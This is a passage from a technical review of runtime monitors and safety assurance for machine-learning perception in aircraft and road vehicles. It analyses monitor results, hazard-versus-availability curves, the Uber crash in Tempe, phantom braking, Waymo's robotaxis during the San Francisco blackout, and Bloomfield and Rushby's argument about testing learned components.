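Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used these counts to test monitors for a network that finds the runway during a landing. Their synthetic images, generated with Google Earth Studio, came from LARD, a public data set of approach views. They treated the operating domain as a cone of normal approach positions and attitudes up to 3 nautical miles out. Of the 12,212 training images, they kept the 7,868 that fell within this cone, using 6,410 images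 of 22 runways for training and 1,458 images of five others for validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 further runways, including some images taken from outside the cone.

The detector was YOLOv5-n, a small network suited to real-time use on board. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together (the usual threshold is 50%). The whole image counted as wrong if the detector missed a runway or predicted an extra box.

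Dario and colleagues ran three monitors in series:

- The domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone. An aircraft would get these from satellite navigation and inertial sensors, but here they came from the data set's records.
- The image monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. It rejected images with a value that was extreme compared with the training images.
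- The network monitor compared values inside the detector with the ranges they had taken during correct detections in training, and rejected anything outside those ranges.

The table gives the results per 1,000 images. The last column follows from the other three.

| Monitors | Wrong and rejected (gain) | Wrong and accepted (hazard) | Right and rejected (cost) | Share of accepted images that were wrong |
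|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Domain | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Image | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Network | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| Domain + image | 74 | 127 | 275 | 19.5% |
| Domain + network | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| Image + network | 71 | 131 | 202 | 18.0% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors rejected 97 of the 202 wrong images (48%) and 311 of the 798 right ones (39%). In words, Dario and colleagues describe the availability cost as the proportion of safe situations wrongly rejected, which could suggest that only 31% of the right images were lost. But their formula divides by all images, so the loss is 311 in every 1,000. (The unmonitored hazard may be slightly too low. Each image contains one runway and the detector found 78.1% of them, which implies at least 219 wrong images per 1,000.)

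The monitors caught nearly half the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images to do it. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught 82 errors instead of 97 and lost 326 right images instead of 311. Of the images the monitors accepted, 17.7% were wrong, compared with 20.2% without any monitor.

Most of the benefit came from the network monitor. Of the images it rejected, 38% had wrong predictions, compared with 22% for the domain monitor, 21% for the image monitor and 20% for the whole test set. Adding the image monitor to the other two rejected another 131 images, but only 18% of those had wrong predictions, no better than picking images at random. Dario and colleagues take the nearly additive gains as evidence that the monitors complement each other, but random monitors would also produce nearly additive gains. They kept the monitors simple to illustrate the method, and conclude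 that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

These results also show why a monitor's accuracy, the share of outputs it judges correctly, is misleading. The three monitors together have an accuracy of 58%. A monitor that never rejects anything scores 80%, because 80% of the outputs are correct, so by this measure every monitor in the table is worse than having none. Ferreira and colleagues warn that accuracy can mislead when one kind of case is much more common than the other. The problem gets worse as detectors improve. If only one output in 1,000 is wrong, a monitor that never rejects anything is 99.9% accurate.

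### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then corrupted the test images in five ways, each at three strengths. The recorded positions stayed the same, so the domain monitor could not detect the corruption. The table gives four of the 15 results, again per 1,000 images.

| Corruption | Hazard without monitor | Image monitor: hazard | Image monitor: cost | Network monitor: hazard | Network monitor: cost |
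|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 242 | 153 | 311 | 192 | 76 |
| Heavy fog | 293 | 12 | 666 | 213 | 90 |
| Medium frosted blur | 386 | 327 | 134 | 326 | 108 |
| Heavy noise | 816 | 0 | 184 | 769 | 85 |

In heavy noise, the image monitor removed the hazard by rejecting every image. In heavy fog it rejected 95% of them, although the detector was right 71% of the time. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are rare. If heavy fog affected 2% of approaches, the image monitor's average loss of availability would rise only from 150 to 160 per 1,000. Their operating domain also excludes fog, so an assessor would probably want the system to reject those images.

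The frosted blur is more worrying because at medium strength it nearly doubled the number of errors, but the image monitor rejected about as many images as it had without corruption (194 per 1,000, compared with 191). The blur presumably left all four measured properties within their normal ranges. The network monitor, which did best on clean images, caught at most a third of the errors under any corruption.

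### Choosing a point on the curve

Each row of the runway table describes a monitor at one setting. If a monitor has an adjustable threshold, engineers can plot its residual hazard against its availability cost at every setting. To do this, they reject the labelled test outputs one at a time, from the highest stated uncertainty to the lowest. With $n$ outputs, each rejected error lowers the hazard by $1/n$, and each rejected correct output raises the availability cost by $1/n$.

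The curve plots hazard against lost availability. It starts at the unmonitored system's hazard and falls to zero, which the system can always reach by rejecting everything. Random rejection gives a straight line between those two points. The further the curve dips below that line, the more useful the uncertainty estimate is.

Choosing a point requires a judgement about harm. If accepting a wrong output is $k$ times as bad as rejecting a right one, the total loss is $k \cdot \text{RH} + \text{AC}$. Rejecting more outputs reduces this loss as long as more than $1/(k+1)$ of the next outputs rejected are wrong, which is the braking threshold in another form. The stated probabilities don't have to be calibrated as long as they rank the outputs correctly, because the error rates come from the test data.

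The same calculation works for the runway monitors, with rejecting every image as a further option that costs 798. Having no monitor is best until $k$ reaches about 1.7. The network monitor alone is best from there to 3.9, and the domain and network monitors together are best up to 4.7. Beyond that, the best choice is to reject every image, and using all three monitors is never best. Misjudging where the runway is must be more than 4.7 times as bad as a needless rejection, so the aircraft would be better off without this camera system. (This is a little harsh on the detector, since some of its "wrong" boxes only just missed the 70% limit and might do no harm.)

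Machine-learning researchers usually plot a related curve of selective risk, the error rate among accepted outputs, against coverage, the share of outputs accepted. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes this curve, and *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that it suits a designer who must keep coverage above a fixed minimum, for example to meet a timetable.

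In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) accept selective risk for setting a threshold but object to averaging it over all thresholds, because the average gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence. They instead average a quantity equal to residual hazard counted per output, which changed the ranking of uncertainty methods on five of six data sets. Even this average includes thresholds that nobody would use on a particular vehicle, so the vehicle's designer should compare curves only over the range of lost availability that the vehicle can tolerate.

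### A monitor with readable rules

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) applies the three measures to a monitor for a car's object detector. The monitor groups driving conditions by weather, type of road, time of day and image quality, and learns a rule for each group. One rule marks the detector as unreliable on city streets on clear nights when the image is dark and has little contrast. The rules are "fuzzy", meaning an image can partly belong to a group. People can read them, so engineers can use them to define the operating domain and as evidence in a safety case.

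Salvi and colleagues trained the monitor on 6,127 images from BDD100K, a public set of driving images, and tested it on another 2,626. When they counted every missed object, the safety gain was 0.0175, the availability cost was 0.0145, and the residual hazard was 0.397. They say the gain was low because they had already excluded the conditions in which the detector was unreliable. But the detector still missed an object in about 41% of the images, so there were many misses left for the monitor to catch.

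They also did a separate count of only the hazardous misses, where the detector overlooked a stopped car ahead. The sum of gain and residual hazard should be the same for every monitor, but in these results it ranges from 0.0038 to 0.0057. Except for the random monitor, the figures are consistent with 13 hazardous misses, divided by all 2,626 images for some monitors and by the roughly 2,290 images within the operating domain for others. The table gives the counts calculated this way.

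| Monitor | Hazardous misses caught | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 of 10 | 0.43 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 5 of 13 | 0.39 |
| Decision tree | 3 of 13 | 0.40 |
| Neural network | 11 of 13 | 0.77 |
| Fuzzy rules | 0 of 13 | 0.03 |

None of the monitors did clearly better than random rejection at the same rate. The neural network caught 11 of the 13 misses, but it also rejected more than three quarters of the images. The fuzzy monitor caught none and still rejected 3% of the images needlessly, so in this test the car would have been slightly better off without it. Salvi and colleagues nevertheless state in their abstract that the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than existing monitors while maintaining availability. The test doesn't show that the monitor is useless either, because even a useful monitor that rejects so few images could easily catch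 none of 13 misses.

### When rejecting a good output does harm

Counting images in this way assumes that a needless rejection reduces availability but not safety, and whether that is true depends on the fallback. Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that can no longer determine its position over a city and must land. A network labels the ground below as building, road, tree and so on, and the system picks out possible landing zones. The monitor re-examines each zone at higher resolution and rejects any that seems to contain a road or a building. If no zone is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is.

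The monitor seemed to remove 80% of the hazard when Guerin and colleagues judged it by the unsafe zones it rejected. When they judged it by where the drone would land, using 420 images, it removed only about a third, with a safety gain of 0.108 and a residual hazard of 0.212. On some images the gain was negative because the monitor rejected a good zone and the drone would have landed somewhere worse. Fallbacks on the road can also do harm. A car may stop across a junction, and Ferreira and colleagues note that handing control to a driver can be hazardous when the situation demands a fast reaction.

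The fallback also determines how much service the system loses to a false alarm. In a driving simulator, Guerin and colleagues tested a car whose emergency braking relied on a pedestrian detector. They ran 53 simulations of 220 frames with disturbances such as smoke and sun flare. In each run, a person stepped out from between parked cars. Any alert from the monitor stopped the car for the rest of the run.

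| How they scored the monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in each frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor caught three quarters of the errors with little loss of availability. Over whole runs, it prevented only half of the roughly eight accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The losses differ so much because a false alarm counts as one lost frame in the first row and as the rest of the trip in the second. If false alarms occurred at random in 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 frames and the car would lose the other 205. A car that slowed briefly and then resumed would lose far less driving time with the same monitor.

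### Errors that last

Scores for single images also don't reflect the order in which errors occur. Suppose two detectors run at ten frames a second and each misses a stopped car in 10% of frames. The first misses it in scattered single frames, and the moving vehicle's tracking software can bridge these gaps using objects stored from earlier frames. The second misses it for ten seconds in a row out of every hundred. Both have a residual hazard of 0.1, but the second is far more likely to cause a crash.

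In Salvi and colleagues' scenario, the tracker loses a car after nine misses in a row, and five more misses lead to a collision. If each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss, the probability of 14 in a row would be $10^{-14}$, but low sun could dazzle the detector and cause all 14 in 1.4 seconds.

Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the effect of such gaps in simulation. They had a car follow another vehicle and hid that vehicle from the driving software, varying the share of time it was hidden and the length of the gaps. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate up to about 75%, then stopped rising. Gap length mattered much more, and the car could often avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

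However, short interruptions can be harmful. In another test, a pedestrian crossed the road and the detector picked them up in every frame, but the tracker sometimes treated them as a new object. When this happened in about half the frames, the software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, and the car did not brake.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) defines a hazard as a pattern of errors over successive frames in a particular driving situation. For example, a car waiting to turn left might miss an oncoming vehicle for long enough to pull out in front of it. The paper's safety-case template limits how often each pattern may occur and uses those limits to derive limits on single-frame errors, which engineers can test on labelled images. To derive the single-frame limits, engineers need to know how strongly errors cluster in time.

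Duration matters for false alarms as well. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a phantom object that stayed in front of a car for 19 seconds. The unneeded braking it called for never exceeded 1.6 m/s² in any single frame, but added up to a speed loss of 26 km/h over the whole period. The paper also compares two laser-based systems. One reported about 10% fewer phantom cars than the other (36,239 against 40,172), but its phantoms lasted longer and called for about 50% more unneeded braking in total. Simply counting false alarms would have favoured this system, even though it reduces availability more.

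Kaul and colleagues calculated these figures from recorded drives, in which no vehicle reacted to the errors. A car that did react might change lanes, or stop detecting the phantom as it slowed. They also found that 65 to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. They recommend their measures for finding cases to investigate, not for certification. Tests on recorded data can also be too optimistic. Ferreira and colleagues cite a comparison in which simulation exposed several safety violations that such tests had missed.

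## What road vehicles did when their perception was uncertain

Most of the results so far come from simulations or recorded drives. Accident reports, regulators' files and companies' own accounts describe what happened on public roads when cars had to act on uncertain perception. The best-documented case of a car acting too late is a fatal collision in Arizona.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The table shows the last seconds before the collision, as the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed them from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

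| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
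| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian early enough, but the software had problems predicting movement. It combined an object's earlier positions with a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane for a vehicle. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and could predict such a crossing only after tracking someone steadily as a pedestrian.

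The software's repeated switching between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown" was itself a warning that its classification was clearly uncertain. Whatever the label, her successive positions would have shown that something was moving towards the car's lane. The simulated tracker that Piazzoni and colleagues tested had a similar weakness.

Uber had also restricted emergency braking. If avoiding a collision required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³, the software delayed braking for one second. Uber told investigators that it wanted to prevent extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the employee time to take over, but no sound alerted the employee when the delay began. If the hazard remained after the delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. If it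 could not, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually. In Tempe the delay began 1.2 seconds before impact and ended with 0.2 seconds left, and the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

False alarms looked so serious partly because the software decided so late. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the point of impact when the label first became "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before the collision. Stopping from 72 km/h at a moderate 4 m/s² takes about 50 metres. Until then, ordinary braking could just have stopped the car in time, and braking for a false alarm would have caused the passengers some delay and discomfort. By 1.2 seconds before the collision, only violent braking could have stopped the car in time.

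Removing the one-second pause would not have been enough by itself. Under Uber's limit on how fast braking could build up, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at roughly 50 to 55 km/h. Uber later raised that limit to 20 m/s³, which would have brought the speed down to about 35 km/h. (These are rough sums from the recorded speeds.)

The fallback was the employee, who was streaming a video on a phone and had spent a third of the driving time looking down. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The NTSB also calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. Uber could have discovered that its fallback was unreliable, because it had a camera pointing at the driver's seat. It also had reason to expect people crossing there, because its cars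 had driven the route about 50,000 times and its operators had occasionally met pedestrians crossing mid-block. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. It also removed the pause. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 40 km/h on a one-mile loop. A car at that speed needs less than a third of the stopping distance it needs at 72 km/h, so the software can wait for much better evidence before braking. The result is therefore weak evidence about false alarms at the speed of the crash.

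### Braking for nothing

Uber had some reason to worry about sudden stops. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended its self-driving test cars 25 times, though that count doesn't show how often the test car had braked needlessly. Better evidence comes from ordinary cars with a driver at the wheel. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, has investigated Tesla and Honda over needless braking in their cars.

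NHTSA investigated Teslas that slowed suddenly while adaptive cruise control was on. When the investigation opened, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) recorded 354 complaints and no crashes. When it closed in June 2026, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) counted about 25,900 complaints, most of them made to Tesla, and still no crashes.

Honda's problem was with automatic emergency braking, a separate function. AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* reported the figures when NHTSA upgraded its main Honda investigation in 2024. Claims Journal (2024) reported that NHTSA had opened another investigation, into two less common models.

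| Cars | Number covered | Complaints | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | 695,000 | 25,900 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and another model | Nearly 3 million | 1,294 | 47 | 112 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 250,712 | 46 | 3 (includes fires) | 2 |

The main Honda investigation had one reported crash for every 28 complaints, while Tesla's had none in 25,900. Neither figure measures the chance that needless braking causes a crash. The Honda figure probably greatly overstates it, because most drivers who feel a brief, harmless jolt never complain, while those who crash often do.

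Even so, the severity of the braking probably explains much of the difference, since emergency braking is designed to be much harder than the Teslas' slowdowns. The Teslas typically lost 16 to 32 km/h over one to three seconds, and drivers usually overrode the slowdown with the accelerator. If a Tesla lost 32 km/h over three seconds, a following car that did not react would close about 13 metres. At 110 km/h, that is about a fifth of a two-second gap but nearly all of a half-second one.

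The Teslas' braking threshold probably no longer suited their sensors. Some of Tesla's complaint and field data matched the timing of its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone in mid-2021. Many drivers reported unexpected braking on sunny roads with shadows. If radar had helped to dismiss such shadows, the same threshold would produce more false alarms without it. Complaints to NHTSA had reached 99 by the end of 2021, and Tesla released updates in February and March 2022. NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Complaints had also risen with publicity, so fading attention may explain part of the fall.

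NHTSA closed the case because it found little demonstrated hazard, but said it had not ruled out a safety defect. Accardi writes in *Key Honda Safety System Under Investigation For Causing Crashes* that Honda had acknowledged 412 reports by the time NHTSA upgraded the smaller Honda investigation. Some owners said dealers had dismissed the braking as normal. If a manufacturer records false alarms as normal operation, it loses the data it needs to set the threshold for braking.

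### The San Francisco power cut

Besides acting late or braking for nothing, a car can cause problems by waiting for a person to help it decide. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests formed a backlog, and some cars blocked the streets while they waited.

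Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They had few problems in the first hours. Requests surged at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and the car drove on by itself after over 96% of them. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as congestion.

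An invented example shows how such a backlog builds. Suppose staff clear 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive. The queue grows by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait five minutes for an answer. If the company then cuts new requests to 30 a minute, the queue still takes another ten minutes to clear. For comparison, The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) put the number of Waymo's remote assistants on duty at about 70 worldwide. To clear 60 requests a minute, each would have to finish one every 70 seconds. (A real queue would eventually level off, because a waiting car doesn't send a second request, but by then much of the fleet would be standing at junctions.)

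The failed assumption was that uncertain cars would get help quickly. A small staff can serve a large fleet if cars need help at different times, but a power cut makes hundreds need it at once. It can also cut them off from that help. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the same outage disrupted mobile networks. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety, who described an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

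Koopman's distinction is fair, but the cars' rule for asking matters too. If the wait grows from ten seconds to five minutes, and the loss from waiting grows in proportion, then by Chow's rule a car should tolerate thirty times as much uncertainty before asking. A threshold that suits a quiet afternoon would therefore make the car ask too often in a blackout. If the car is told that the queue is long, it can also avoid dark junctions or park before it reaches one, instead of tolerating more risk there.

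The waiting cars disrupted emergency services and public transit in San Francisco. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) listed 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a public transit vehicle for 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Suspending the service did not quickly clear the streets, as most of the incident reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers.

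During an emergency in June 2025, dispatchers had already called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message. On the day of the power cut, Waymo's cars detected dark signals from about noon, five hours before the surge. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals.

Tesla (2026) told the same commission that its cars completed all their rides that day. Those cars used driver assistance, with a person at the wheel who could take over. The comparison favours a human driver as a fallback in a blackout, but paying one for every car removes much of the reason for using robotaxis.

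### Driving "more decisively"

Waymo also gave its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively". The cars now proceed without human help in some situations where they would previously have requested it.

This could be safe if the new information reduces the uncertainty. Suppose that on a normal day one signal in 1,000 is dark, and the camera mistakes one lit signal in 10,000 for a dark one. About 9% of "dark" readings are then wrong, which is ample reason to ask. In a blackout that darkens 90% of signals, the camera is no more accurate, but only about one "dark" reading in 90,000 is wrong because most signals really are dark.

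The benefit disappears if the outage information is out of date. When power returns to a street, the error rate goes back to 9%, but a car that still has the street marked as dark treats the reading as nearly certain. Knowing about the blackout also does not tell the car whether a cyclist is about to cross. The case for the change therefore depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car not to go, and why. If they almost always confirmed the car's own plan, the requests added delay but little safety. Waymo's two accounts do not include that figure.

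### Emergency scenes

Driverless cars also got in the way of ambulance crews and firefighters on ordinary days. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that it had found a pattern of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It demanded that developers fix the problem and announced meetings with them by the end of the month.

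A car that blocks an ambulance may have stopped because its perception was uncertain. Making cars stop at a lower level of uncertainty would make this error more common, but making them stop only at a higher level would lead more of them to drive into emergency scenes. To reduce both errors, cars need to recognise these scenes more reliably and have a better fallback than stopping where they are, such as pulling aside or backing away while the route is still clear.

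Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) presented the letter as aimed mainly at Waymo, which was operating driverless cars in 11 US cities. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* reported that in June a police officer had to move a Waymo so that responders could reach a gas explosion at a block of flats. The letter specified no penalties, but NHTSA said it would keep using its enforcement powers.

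Waymo had answered similar complaints earlier in the year. AI Directory reported that San Francisco's fire chief said Waymo's cars were frequently blocking fire stations, and that an Austin police leader said they often ignored officers' hand signals. Waymo replied that it valued the feedback and had trained more than 35,000 emergency responders. That training helps responders move a stalled car, but it doesn't make the car any better at recognizing hand signals.

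That November, Waymo filed two recalls of its driving software, one of them because cars could enter closed freeway lanes. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the other recall covered 4,488 cars and was filed because cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals at junctions. The cars should have deferred to the police in these cases. Requesting confirmation less often could make such errors more common, but that possibility is not evidence that the change made after the power cut caused them.

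California had barred Waymo's cars from its freeways days before. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that, according to the state, three cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to pass a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. The state called the robotaxi an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy.

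A recall doesn't show that the problem is solved. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 after its cars had driven past stopped school buses that were flashing their red lights. A year later, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. A growing fleet and closer attention could explain some of that, so a proper test would compare violations per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update.

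### What the logs leave out

All these cases became public because something went wrong or drivers complained. They can show how a rule fails, but not how often it prevents harm. Fleet crash rates, which are relevant to the arguments for and against learned components, provide some of that information.

Much of the evidence also comes from the companies. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first declined to give the number of stalled cars, citing trade secrets. Waymo later disclosed totals, but San Francisco still lacked the location and duration of each stop. Waymo knew of two times that first responders had moved its cars during the power cut, while the city had documented at least four and considered that an undercount.

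The largest gap in these records is the software's estimate of its own uncertainty. The published timeline from Tempe contains labels and predicted paths, but no probability that the object was a person. The complaint counts for Tesla and Honda don't show what the software had detected when it braked, or with what probability, and Waymo did not disclose the level of uncertainty at which a car requested help. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the uncertainty estimates were wrong or the software used accurate estimates badly. To distinguish the two, a company would have to record the estimated probability and the threshold at each decision, the action taken, and what was actually there. For requests to remote staff, it would also have to record the car's own plan, the waiting time and the answer.

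## Why assessors distrust learned components, and the replies

Outsiders can't see the probabilities on which driverless cars act. Even an assessor with full access to the logs would have to decide how anyone could know that a component whose workings nobody fully understands will almost never fail. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in the assurance of critical software, set out the sceptical case in full. It has three premises:

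1. For the most serious failures, the acceptable rate is so low that testing alone cannot demonstrate it.
2. In conventional systems, engineers make up the difference by understanding the design well enough to be confident that it contains few or no faults.
3. Nobody understands a large neural network that well.

A safety case therefore cannot assume that a learned component achieves such a rate. This claim is only about what anyone can show, and Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a system without such assurance may still behave well in general.

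### How much testing a very low failure rate needs

Under aviation rules, a catastrophic failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined lifetime of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that lifetime at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes, so the rules allow no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Testing a single copy of a system for a billion hours would take about 115,000 years, and testing 1,000 copies day and night would still take more than a century.

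Even then, the result would be weak. Suppose an assessor starts out with no idea of the failure rate and treats all rates as equally plausible. After $n$ hours without a failure, the probability of no failure in the next $t$ hours is

$$\frac{n}{n+t}$$

With no other evidence, a billion failure-free hours of testing gives only a 50% chance of getting through another billion without a failure. For a 95% chance, the test would have to last 19 times as long as the period it is meant to cover. Littlewood and Strigini made this argument about conventional software in 1993, as did Butler and Finelli, so it began as a warning about all critical software.

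How far the argument applies to cars depends on how safe they have to be. American drivers have a little over 10 fatal accidents per billion miles. At an average of 30 mph, that is about one in 3 million hours, some 300 times the aviation limit. If a driverless car only has to match human drivers, a large fleet could drive enough to show that it does. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept that standard. Germany now has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and they quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even 320 from driverless cars would be a disaster. Bloomfield and Rushby think the target could plausibly be 100 or 1,000 times safer than human drivers, which would be about as strict as the aviation limit.

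### What knowledge of the design adds

Assessors can certify airliners because they first examine the design, and may end up, say, 95% confident that it contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, $n$ failure-free hours then support a prediction of about $10n$ more. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, is conservative because it assumes that if there is a fault, its failure rate is whatever would make the prediction worst.

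Let $\theta$ be the prior confidence that the system has no fault, and $\lambda$ the failure rate if it has one. After $n$ failure-free hours, the probability of no failure in the next $t$ hours is at least

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \frac{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda(n+t)}}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-\lambda n}}$$

The worst fault is one that would probably cause no failure during the test but would probably cause one in later use. For $\theta = 0.95$ and $t = 10n$, it causes a failure about once every $4n$ hours. It has a 78% chance of causing no failure during the test and a 9% chance of causing none in the next $10n$ hours. The table gives the guaranteed probability of no failure for three levels of prior confidence.

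| Prior confidence in no fault | Next $n$ hours | Next $10n$ hours |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98.7% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 83% | 60% |
| 10% | 48% | 16% |

Most of the confidence comes from the prior. An assessor who is 95% sure there is no fault is already at least 95% sure there will be no failure over any period, and the test raises this only to 96.4% over $10n$ hours. That still leaves up to a 3.6% chance of failure, so the prior for an airliner would need to be much stronger than 95%.

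This reasoning lets a system enter service with a feasible amount of testing. If all copies together will run for 100,000 hours in the first year, 10,000 failure-free test hours are enough, which ten copies can complete in six weeks. The first year's experience then supports a prediction for the larger fleet of the second year, and so on. This procedure is known as bootstrapping. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, objects to it when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it needs a well-founded prior. They also concede that it exposes early users to more risk, but consider that risk acceptable if the prior is sound.

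### Why the prior is hard to justify for a neural network

For conventional software, confidence comes from checking the code against a specification. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, write that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of this step, although it relies mostly on code review, automated analysis and testing. They trace the accidents to earlier steps, where engineers decide what the system must do to be safe. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the design did not protect against a single faulty sensor. The aviation record therefore supports the claim that people can verify code they understand.

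A perception network lacks both things this check compares. Engineers cannot specify in terms of pixels what counts as a pedestrian. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* uses the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people intend and what they manage to specify. Engineers also cannot read code to find out why the network labelled one shape a bin and another a person, because the labels depend on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, note that mathematical proof works for small networks, but not for those large enough to interpret a street. Researchers have linked some groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider this well short of the understanding they need.

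The more basic difficulty is that everyone knows the network makes mistakes. One of the detectors Mahin and colleagues tested missed 45% of people even in images taken on clear days. An assessor can't be 95% confident that such a component is free of faults, and so can't use the tenfold prediction for it.

The assessor could instead make the claim about the whole car, for example that it never overlooks a person for long enough to hit them. This could be true of a car with an imperfect detector, because one missed frame rarely matters. But to believe it before testing, the assessor would need to know when the detector's errors cluster, which again requires understanding the network. Retraining also weakens the assessor's confidence, because it can change the network's behaviour anywhere, whereas after a small change to conventional code, engineers can often review only the parts it affects.

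### Small changes and rare situations

Tests are more informative if similar inputs give similar results, but image classifiers can fail badly at this. Researchers can alter an image so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier gives a completely different answer. Small stickers on a real traffic sign can have the same effect. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, methods that guarantee stable answers work only for fairly simple networks. Stable answers can also be wrong, since a network that gave every image the same label would be perfectly stable.

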